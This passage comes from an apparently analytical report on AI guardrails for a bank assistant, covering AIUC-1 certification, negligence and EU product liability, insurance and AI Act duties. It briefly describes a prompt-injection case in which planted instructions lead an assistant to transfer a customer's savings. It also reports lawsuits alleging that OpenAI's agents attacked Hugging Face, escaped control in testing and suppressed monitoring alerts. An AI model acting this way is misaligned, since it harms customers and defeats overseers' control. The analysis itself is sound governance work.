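Suppose AIUC would earn $50,000 from a client with a doubtful product and a 2% chance of a $5 million claim, which makes the expected claim $100,000. If AIUC would pay all of it, AIUC should turn the client away. If other insurers have taken on 80% of the risk, AIUC's expected cost is only $20,000 and it can expect to profit from the client. If a client buys a certificate but no insurance, AIUC risks only its reputation. The incentive to turn away doubtful products also works only for harms that lead to claims, and a customer who gives up after a filter blocks a harmless question is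 unlikely to make one. A buyer who wants to rely on AIUC's argument should ask whether the vendor is insured, for how much, and who would pay.

AIUC sells certificates and acknowledges its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should inform a bank's judgement and "never substitute for" it. It also proposed wording under which a vendor's certificate would not by itself show that a bank had configured a product properly. This is good advice, and it means that a bank can't treat AIUC-1 as the end of its own review.

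The scheme has gained other supporters. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC developed the standard with the Cloud Security Alliance, the law firm Orrick and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance also lists AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry of security assessments. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) became a fully accredited assessor in November. Their support makes it easier for a buyer to accept the certificate, but as of July 2026 AIUC still ran the technical tests and made the final decision. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality site, describes the standard as a commercial initiative by a single small company.

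### What buyers ask vendors

A certificate matters commercially when buyers start to ask for it. American companies that sell software to other businesses already know this from SOC 2, a report in which an independent accountant assesses a vendor's controls in areas such as security and privacy. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets the criteria for SOC 2, has now begun to address AI.

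In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC to offer certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the service as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The partnership partly answers Zeltser's criticism that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority, since the AICPA has the standing that AIUC lacks.

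The AICPA has also proposed changes to SOC 2 itself. The draft adds "points of focus" on model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the disclosure of AI-generated outputs (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Points of focus help auditors apply the SOC 2 criteria and are not separate requirements. Still, once auditors routinely ask how a vendor deals with prompt manipulation, many vendors will find it easier to show a filter than to explain why they don't have one. This could affect far more companies than AIUC-1 does, because many buyers already ask for SOC 2 reports. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to audits starting on or after 31 December 2027.

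Some companies still announce that they are the first of their kind to earn an AIUC-1 certificate, which suggests that the certificates are fairly rare so far. BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, announced in November 2026 that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). KPMG presents itself as the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability.

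Software for managing audits can spread a standard further. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) announced in July that companies could track AIUC-1 controls in Drata's product. Drata attributes the demand to slow purchasing and "ad hoc" reviews of AI vendors. Aguardic sells a package of 13 filtering rules, some labelled with the AIUC-1 control they are meant to satisfy, such as B005. Such labels are probably the easiest way for a particular product to benefit from a general requirement, because a vendor under pressure to get certified may well choose a tool that already lists the control numbers. NVIDIA or anyone else could add them to a free library.

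Buyers also send vendors their own questions. American universities use a shared questionnaire called HECVAT, and version 4, released in 2025, has a section on AI. One of its questions is whether a product limits a language model's privileges by default. Like OWASP's list for agents, this question concerns what the model can do, so a vendor couldn't satisfy it by installing a text filter.

Public purchasing rules are broader still. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies that high-impact AI should, where practicable, have "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". A guardrail could serve as that fail-safe, but so could a human reviewer or an off switch. In a December 2025 memo, the same office listed the minimum that agencies should get from anyone selling them a language model: an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or system,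 resources for users, and a way for users to report problems. The list does not include a filter, and one that blocked too many political questions could even count against the vendor, because the memo carries out an executive order requiring federal language models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated its model contract clauses in March 2025. For high-risk systems, the clauses require suppliers to provide risk management, logging and human oversight, in line with the EU AI Act. A supplier might use a guardrail library for some of this work, but the clauses do not specify which software to use.

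So far, buyers are asking for certificates, documents and limits on what AI can do, rather than for the free libraries. The bank can get much better information by asking questions that a vendor can't answer with a screenshot.

| Easy question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Do you filter inputs and outputs? | How many of our 300 harmful messages did you flag, and how many of our 3,000 ordinary ones? |
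| Which guardrail software do you use? | Which checks are on, at what thresholds, and who can change them? |
| Are you certified? | Which agent, tools, model versions and data did the audit cover, and what did the latest quarterly test find? |
| Do you limit what the agent can do? | How many of our 300 wrong tool calls went through? |

The questions about the audit's coverage and the latest test follow Zeltser's advice to buyers. To answer the other questions, the vendor must run the bank's test sample, which some will resist. A large bank can insist on this before signing a contract, but a small one may have to accept the certificate instead.

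### Symbols of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying why organisations adopt structures like these and how courts treat them, mainly in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with visible measures such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another until any respectable employer was expected to have them. Some of them reduced discrimination, while others mostly made the employer look fair.

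Edelman argued that courts then learned from the employers. Judges first mention such a structure in their decisions, then treat it as relevant to whether the employer obeyed the law, and finally defer to it, inferring compliance from its existence without asking whether it works. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the organisations the law is supposed to regulate end up shaping its meaning.

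*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal court decisions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. All three kinds of response became more common over the period. Deference was most likely when the people suing had little power and when judges had to rule on something they couldn't observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

Guardrails fit the early part of this theory quite well. Many laws and standards are vague about what counts as adequate protection, and a filter is visible, easy to install and easy to document. Consultants, auditors and software companies recommend filters to one another's clients, and most of them earn money when a company adopts one. If Edelman is right, a judge might accept a certificate with B005 ticked as proof that the bank took reasonable care, even if the filter missed most harmful messages.

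But a guardrail's performance is much easier to measure than an employer's motives. An expert witness could run the bank's filter on a few hundred messages and report how many it caught. The bank's logs might also show how the filter handled the message that caused the harm. Judges would have less reason to rely on a symbol if one side gave them this evidence. The theory's prediction is therefore most worrying for companies that keep no logs and never test their filters, since a screenshot may be the only evidence available.

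A more favourable view is that checklists raise the minimum level of protection. A vendor that would otherwise have no filter might install Llama Guard 3 to satisfy B005. In Bloomberg's test, that model missed most problem messages but almost never flagged ordinary ones, so it would make the vendor's customers a little safer with little disruption. This would be true even if the auditor didn't understand guard models.

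Research on surgery gives some support to both views. When eight hospitals around the world introduced a World Health Organization checklist, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to a 2009 study. Ontario later made surgical checklists compulsory for its hospitals. A 2014 study of 101 of them found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could have been due to chance, even though the hospitals reported that they used the checklist in nearly all operations. One plausible explanation is that teams in the first study received training and changed how they worked, while some in Ontario mainly filled in the form. (Ontario's hospitals also had a lower death rate to begin with, which left less room to improve.)

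Employment research suggests that structures are more than symbolic when they make particular people responsible for progress. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American private-sector workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Committees, dedicated staff and formal plans, which assigned responsibility, did more. For AI vendors, the nearest equivalents are AIUC-1's requirements that a named person approve changes and that somebody fix the problems found in regular tests. A configuration screenshot is closer to a training attendance record, because it doesn't make anyone responsible for results.

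A checklist can do harm if a company stops working on safety once it has met the listed requirements. A vendor that had planned to measure its filter might cancel the work on learning that B005 doesn't require it, and a bank might skip its own test because the vendor is certified. It isn't yet clear whether checklists discourage testing more often than they prompt careless vendors to install a first filter. AIUC may eventually find out because, as an insurer, it should learn how often certified agents cause losses and whether those with measured filters cause fewer. If they do, AIUC would have a financial reason to make the performance report core evidence and the screenshot supplemental.

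## Liability and insurance when a guarded system causes harm

AIUC loses money if an agent it insures causes a claim, but the injured customer will usually sue the company that ran the agent. Suppose a bank's assistant reads a document containing planted instructions and sends a customer's savings to a stranger. The customer sues, and the bank's lawyers reply that the bank ran NeMo Guardrails, as many other companies do. Under negligence law, the bank pays if it was careless, and common practice is part of the evidence for deciding whether it was. A company may have to pay under product liability law even if it was careful.

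### Common practice as evidence

A person suing a company for negligence generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would, and that this caused harm for which the law allows compensation.

The leading American case on industry custom, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned two tugs whose barges sank in a gale in 1928. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs unseaworthy because a suitable receiver cost little. Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

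American courts still treat following custom as evidence of care and departing from it as evidence of negligence, but neither decides the case. German law, which would probably apply to a bank in Frankfurt, is at least as strict. The civil code demands the care that a situation requires, which can be more than people usually take. If a customer sues for breach of contract, the bank has to prove that it wasn't at fault.

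A company that relies on industry custom also has to prove that the custom exists. Download counts wouldn't prove that using NeMo Guardrails is customary. It would be much easier to show that companies commonly filter inputs and outputs, but that evidence would hurt a bank with no filter more than it would help a bank whose filter failed.

Courts defer more to some professions. In many American states, doctors who follow accepted medical practice have generally met the standard of care, but American courts have mostly refused to treat programmers as professionals in this sense.

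### Comparing cost with harm

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand described reasonable care as a comparison of costs. For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, leaving the precaution out is negligent if:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a loss without it and with it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a guardrail costs the bank $50,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 5% to 2%. The expected saving is 3% of $2 million, or $60,000 a year, which is more than the guardrail costs, so leaving it out looks negligent.

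This result depends heavily on how much the guardrail reduces the chance of a loss, which few companies can estimate well. If the guardrail cut the chance only to 3%, it would save $40,000 and leaving it out would look reasonable. Llama Guard 3 caught 22% of the problem messages in Bloomberg's finance test. A guardrail that prevented 22% of losses would cut the chance from 5% to 3.9% and save $22,000 a year. A bank that had tested a guardrail on its own messages would have a much better basis for its estimate.

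The calculation above also leaves out the customers the guardrail wrongly blocks. If it blocks 2,000 a year and each loses $10 worth of time, that adds $20,000 and brings the full cost to $70,000, which is more than the guardrail saves.

Other precautions also affect whether leaving out the guardrail is defensible. Suppose the bank could spend $5,000 on a transfer limit that cuts the chance of a loss from 5% to 2.5%. The limit would reduce the expected loss by $50,000, so leaving it out would be much harder to defend than leaving out the guardrail. If the bank then added the guardrail and cut the chance to 1%, the expected loss would fall by another $30,000, which is less than the guardrail costs.

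Courts seldom have figures this neat, and some harms, such as distress, have no market price. The test also doesn't account for who bears the loss. Even with the guardrail in the original example, a 2% annual chance of a $2 million loss remains, an average of $40,000 a year. If the bank took reasonable care, its customers bear that loss under negligence law.

### What courts have decided

American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A bank customer may therefore do better to sue for breach of contract, violation of consumer protection law, or negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information that someone relies on).

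In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over its chatbot's advice. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

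The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't specify what safeguards would have been enough. The chatbot's answer was wrong but inoffensive, so a filter based on a hazard list like Llama Guard's would have missed it, but a check against the airline's own policy page might have caught it.

A California statute has barred a similar argument since January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, including that it took reasonable care.

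*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) gives more support to companies that rely on industry practice. ChatGPT had falsely summarized a lawsuit as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. On negligence, the judge relied on evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing false output and repeatedly warned its users. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. This is fairly close to the deference Edelman described, although a claimant with an expert witness and test results might have done better.

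In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about design defects. The judge did not decide whether the app's safeguards were inadequate, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before a jury could consider the question.

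### What plaintiffs allege

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed a complaint against OpenAI. They alleged that its moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company did nothing to stop the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the parents' figures are right, the software detected the risk, and the dispute is about what OpenAI should have done in response.

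Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes an April 2026 complaint by a plaintiff, identified as Doe, who reported a user to OpenAI. Doe alleges that OpenAI called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict the user's account. The claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that they ignored safety warnings and hid serious risks from the public (Fortune, 2026). Its legal grounds include negligence and strict liability, and it is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

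California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. The state alleges that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law.

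OpenAI's reply is partly an appeal to common practice. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that this wouldn't fully answer a negligence claim, and it's even less of an answer to a claim that a company misled the public.

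These suits are against a company that develops models, and the California case concerns internal tests rather than a customer's chatbot. The deception claims are still relevant to the bank, because if it advertises that guardrails keep customers safe, it may have to defend that statement as well as the guardrails.

### Liability without carelessness

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It expressly treats software as a product. The directive applies to products that enter the EU market or go into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.)

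An assistant that the bank launched earlier generally stays under the old rules, but a later change can bring it under the new ones. This can happen, for instance, if the change increases the risk and alters the product's purpose in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee. Giving a question-answering assistant the power to freeze cards could well be such a change.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product even if people only use it over the internet. A bank is a manufacturer if it develops its own assistant or puts its name on one that another company built. But the directive covers only some kinds of damage, and most of the harm a bank's assistant could cause isn't among them.

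| What the assistant does | Does the directive cover the harm? |
|---|---|
| Sends a customer's savings to a stranger | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Reveals a customer's account number | Not by itself, though data protection law may apply |
| Offers women worse loans than men | Not by itself |
| Destroys a customer's private files | Yes, if the customer doesn't use them for work and can't restore them free of charge |
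| Causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |

A company whose assistant gives health advice or acts as a companion is therefore much more exposed to liability than a bank whose assistant answers questions about card disputes. The bank's customer would have to rely mainly on contract law and financial services rules.

### When a guardrail makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a warning label can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must consider all the circumstances. If a product is meant to prevent damage, like the smoke alarm mentioned in the recitals, those circumstances include any failure to prevent it. A commercial guardrail sold to protect vulnerable users seems to be such a product. Missing one message wouldn't necessarily make it defective, since nobody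 can reasonably expect a guardrail to catch everything, but bold advertising would make a miss harder to excuse.

This test gives industry custom much less weight than negligence law does. If every companion chatbot uses the same guard model and that model regularly misses signs of a crisis, all of those products could be defective.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when the law requires it, if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. They must also presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.

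Another presumption, likely to matter for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so it isn't enough to show that the company's own engineers didn't know. Missed messages and prompt injection are both well documented, so a company would struggle to call either undiscoverable, though it might have a case for a completely new kind of attack.

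If an attacker exploits a weakness that makes the product defective, the company is still just as liable to the injured person. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, which might apply to a customer who deliberately bypassed the guardrails.

### Who pays for a defect in free software

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the bank builds such software into its assistant, an injured customer can claim from the bank but not from the volunteers who wrote it. The exemption may well protect the maintainers of the outside copy of LLM Guard, as long as they don't supply it commercially.

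NVIDIA's position is less clear. It gives NeMo Guardrails away but also sells an enterprise version, and the directive can cover software that a company supplies free for business reasons. Meta may have more difficulty, because the recitals describe open-source licences as ones that let anyone use and change the software, and Meta's Llama 4 licence restricts who may do so.

If a guardrail's maker is also liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either the maker or the bank. If the bank pays, it can try to recover some of the money from the maker. Small software companies may ask the bank to waive that right in their contract, and the directive protects such waivers. Germany's draft law left out this protection because its government considered existing contract law sufficient, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de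 Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

A manufacturer that can still update its product remains responsible if the product becomes unsafe because it lacks a necessary update. A company that keeps LLM Guard in its assistant therefore can't excuse a known security flaw by saying that Protect AI stopped fixing the code.

### An uneven start across the EU

The directive applies to companies only through national law, which each EU country has to pass by 9 December 2026. Several look likely to be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known public progress.

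Germany has since passed its law, which covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The Bundestag had scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Northern Ireland has the same deadline, although it isn't in the EU (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

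In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person might be able to claim compensation from the state.

The national laws will also differ. Freeman and colleagues list Germany among the countries that planned to keep the defence based on the state of knowledge, while Finland's draft doesn't include it. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to qualify for the presumption about complex products, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. A company that sells one assistant across Europe would be wise to plan for the strictest version.

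### What a free licence disclaims

NVIDIA supplies its toolkit under Apache 2.0, which provides software "as is", without warranties, and excludes most liability for damage from using it. LLM Guard's MIT licence has similar terms. These terms affect the bank, which accepted the licence, but they don't take away the rights of a customer who never agreed to it. The bank could therefore have to compensate a customer for a failure in free software and be unable to recover the money from the software's maker.

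German law doesn't let anyone disclaim liability for deliberate harm in advance, and no contract can reduce what an injured person receives under the EU directive. But the directive compensates only individuals, so the bank can't use it to claim for its own lost business.

A company that wants a supplier to share the risk usually has to pay for that. The Apache 2.0 license lets a company that redistributes licensed software sell its own warranty with it. Some suppliers promise to cover certain legal claims if customers keep particular safeguards on. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over its Copilot products' output, provided they used the products' built-in guardrails and content filters. The promise gives customers a legal reason to use specific guardrails, but it applies to Microsoft's own guardrails and covers only copyright claims.

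### State laws that reward a framework

Some American states give legal protection to companies that follow a recognised framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including simulated attacks. It also protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework.

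The Act's defence is narrow because the Act mainly bans intentional misconduct, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A bank couldn't use it as a general defence to a customer's negligence claim. Following NIST's profile also takes much more than a filter.

Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law gives companies a defence to certain claims in private lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a listed framework. In 2025 Texas passed a law that protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages in such lawsuits if they follow suitable security standards. Both laws refer to frameworks that cover a whole security programme, so installing NeMo Guardrails alone wouldn't qualify a company for either protection.

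### Logs in court

If a message reaches the model and leads to a harmful reply, the bank's logs may be the best evidence for either the bank or the customer about whether the bank took enough care.

| What the bank's records contain | How they could help the bank | How they could help the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The message scored 0.65 and the threshold was 0.7 | The check was running as intended | The bank's own software had rated the message as fairly risky |
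| A developer raised the threshold from 0.5 in March | Test results from March justify the change | Nobody tested the effect |
| The guardrail flagged the message and an employee released it | A person considered the case | The bank knew about the risk and went ahead |

The reasons for a setting can matter more than the setting itself. The second row of this table could become good evidence for the bank if it came with a short note giving the test results, the number of customers wrongly blocked and the name of the person who approved the threshold.

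Keeping fewer records can weaken a company's position in court. If EU or national law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't, a court applying the new directive must presume it is defective unless the company proves otherwise. In American federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant electronic records. If it deliberately destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to the company.

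A plaintiff can also accuse a company of refusing to share records. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Boone reports that the complaint also uses OpenAI's openness against it, citing the company's own disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts.

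Under the directive, a company may have to disclose new documents compiled from its existing records. The bank should therefore be able to reconstruct which model, guardrail version, policy and threshold it was using on a given day. Claimants can sue up to ten years after a product enters the market, or 25 years for some slow-developing injuries. Data protection law limits how long the bank may store personal data, so it can't simply keep every conversation that long. It could keep configurations and test results for longer than customers' messages.

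In American federal courts, a customer generally can't use a company's later safety improvement to prove that the company was negligent, so fear of admitting a mistake shouldn't stop a bank from fixing a bad guardrail threshold.

### What insurers exclude

Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover an AI-related loss depends on their general wording. Some insurers have begun to exclude such losses explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury.

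These exclusions matter less to the bank than they might seem to, because general liability insurance mostly doesn't cover a customer's purely financial loss. The bank needs professional liability insurance for such losses. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for this type of policy and for directors' insurance. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A bank with this exclusion in its professional liability policy would have no cover under it for its assistant's mistakes, however good its guardrails were.

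The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG had no plans to use its exclusions at that point, so a filing with a regulator is weak evidence that a particular customer has lost cover. The bank has to read its own policy and any endorsements (added pages that change the main terms). Reed Smith recommends checking product liability, cyber and technology policies against the new EU rules.

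### What insurers sell and ask

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that pays for certain claims and legal costs when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

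A policy of this kind may not cover a guardrail that was weak from the start. If the guardrail caught 22% of problem messages when the policy began and still catches 22%, its performance hasn't fallen. The bank should find out which measurement the insurer uses, on what data, and whether the policy pays for harmful replies or only for a decline in average accuracy. It should also check whether the policy covers the assistant's actions, such as transfers, as well as what it writes.

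Munich Re and Armilla assess the model and how well it works before offering performance cover. For ordinary liability or cyber policies, underwriters are more likely to rely on questions about where the company uses AI, who reviews important decisions, how it tests its systems and what its suppliers have promised to pay for. A guardrail can help the company answer some of these questions, but there is no public evidence that insurers commonly require NeMo Guardrails or any other free library. The free libraries therefore don't yet qualify as a de facto standard by the measure of insurer demand.

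That could change quickly for guardrails in general. Around 2021, after a wave of ransomware attacks, many cyber insurers began requiring multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password. They usually let the customer choose the product. An insurer could similarly encourage filtering through its prices. A $15,000 discount on the bank's premium would reduce the effective cost of the $50,000 guardrail to $35,000.

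The bank then has to describe its safeguards accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a manufacturer, International Control Services, alleging that the company had misrepresented its use of multi-factor authentication when applying for cyber insurance. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. If the bank tells an insurer that it checks all inputs, outputs and tool calls, but its configuration file contains only an input check, it could be uninsured when its assistant sends the money to a stranger.

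## Guardrails and the obligations of the EU AI Act

Banks can't opt out of the EU AI Act, which regulates whole AI systems, mainly according to their purpose, and doesn't require any particular guardrail library. Legally, a guardrail is one of several ways to carry out duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight. Nearly all of these duties apply to an assistant that assesses loan applicants, but few apply to one that answers questions about card disputes.

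### The dates

The AI Act's strictest requirements haven't started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or hiring, must now comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, has until 2 August 2028. Many guides still give 2 August 2026, which was the original date for stand-alone systems.

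| What applies | From |
|---|---|
| The original list of banned uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| New bans on sexual imagery | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

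The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so the duty to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot started on time.

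A high-risk system already in use on the new date stays outside the requirements until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that launched a credit assistant in November 2027 could therefore avoid most of the duties for years by leaving its design unchanged. The bank has a reason not to improve its guardrails, since a supervisor might treat a new guard model as a significant change. A new threshold probably wouldn't count, but letting a guardrail reject applications might. Freezing the design would still be a bad idea, because attackers will keep finding new ways around the guardrails and customers can sue whether or not the Act applies.

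### Two versions of the bank's assistant

The first version of the assistant explains fees, looks up the dispute rules and freezes cards. None of these tasks is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The second version also judges whether a customer is likely to repay a loan. That puts it on the list, which includes AI intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. This entry covers only assessments of individuals, not companies, and exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

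Some listed systems are exempt from the requirements because they do only a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting documents. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which they do if they automatically evaluate things like people's finances or behaviour. A credit assessment almost always involves profiling.

The two versions can be hard to keep separate. A customer might ask the first version, "Would I get a loan of €20,000?" If the assistant looks at the customer's income and replies "probably", it comes close to assessing the customer's credit. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, as the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents describe it. The bank can state that the assistant isn't for credit decisions and use a dialog rail to send questions like this to a loan adviser.

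This is one of the more useful things a guardrail can do under the Act, because it keeps the assistant's behaviour consistent with the bank's paperwork. An occasional miss probably wouldn't make the system high-risk. But if the logs showed hundreds of informal credit assessments a month, the bank would struggle to argue that it never intended them.

A bank that buys a question-answering assistant from a vendor and adapts it to assess credit can unintentionally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The July amendment specifies that the vendor must then give the bank technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, so the bank should check for such a statement before adapting the product.

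Providers of credit systems check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. A supervisor, usually the national financial regulator, may ask for the evidence later. So no outsider might examine the bank's guardrails until something has gone wrong.

### What customers must be told

Article 50 applies to both versions. It first requires the provider to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must appear no later than the first interaction. The bank can meet this requirement with a fixed opening message in the app or in a NeMo dialog rail, without using a guard model. A screenshot is decent evidence here because the duty concerns what customers see, but the bank should check every language and channel.

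The second, harder rule requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Tools that help with standard editing or barely change what the user supplied are exempt. A chatbot's replies don't fit that exemption well, so the bank should assume the rule covers them.

Guard models don't mark text. The bank could attach a label to each message as it leaves the system, or rely on a watermark from its model supplier. One common kind of watermark makes the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that software can detect. An output guardrail that rewrites the reply can weaken this pattern, so the bank should test the marking after the last guardrail has run. If a dialog rail returns wording that the bank's staff wrote, the text isn't AI-generated and probably needs no mark.

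As deployer of the credit assistant, the bank must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The written reasoning of a guard model like gpt-oss-safeguard would be a poor source for that explanation because it concerns whether a message broke a policy, rather than why the bank refused a loan.

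### The credit assistant, article by article

Suppose the credit assistant runs NeMo Guardrails with a guard model, a check of replies against the bank's documents, and limits on tool calls. The table compares this fairly thorough installation with the main duties for high-risk systems.

| Article | What a guardrail contributes | What it cannot supply | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Reduces some known risks, such as data leaks | A list of the system's risks and a decision on how much risk is acceptable | Risk analysis, tests against limits set beforehand, approval of the remaining risk |
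| 10, data | Can remove personal data from records before anyone reuses them | Suitable, representative data for the credit model | Where the data came from, its gaps, tests for bias |
| 11, technical documentation | A configuration file and perhaps a model card | A description of the rest of the system | A full file on design, data, testing and third-party tools |
| 12, logging | Records of scores, flags and blocks | Records of the credit model's inputs and results | A sample application that an outsider can reconstruct from the logs |
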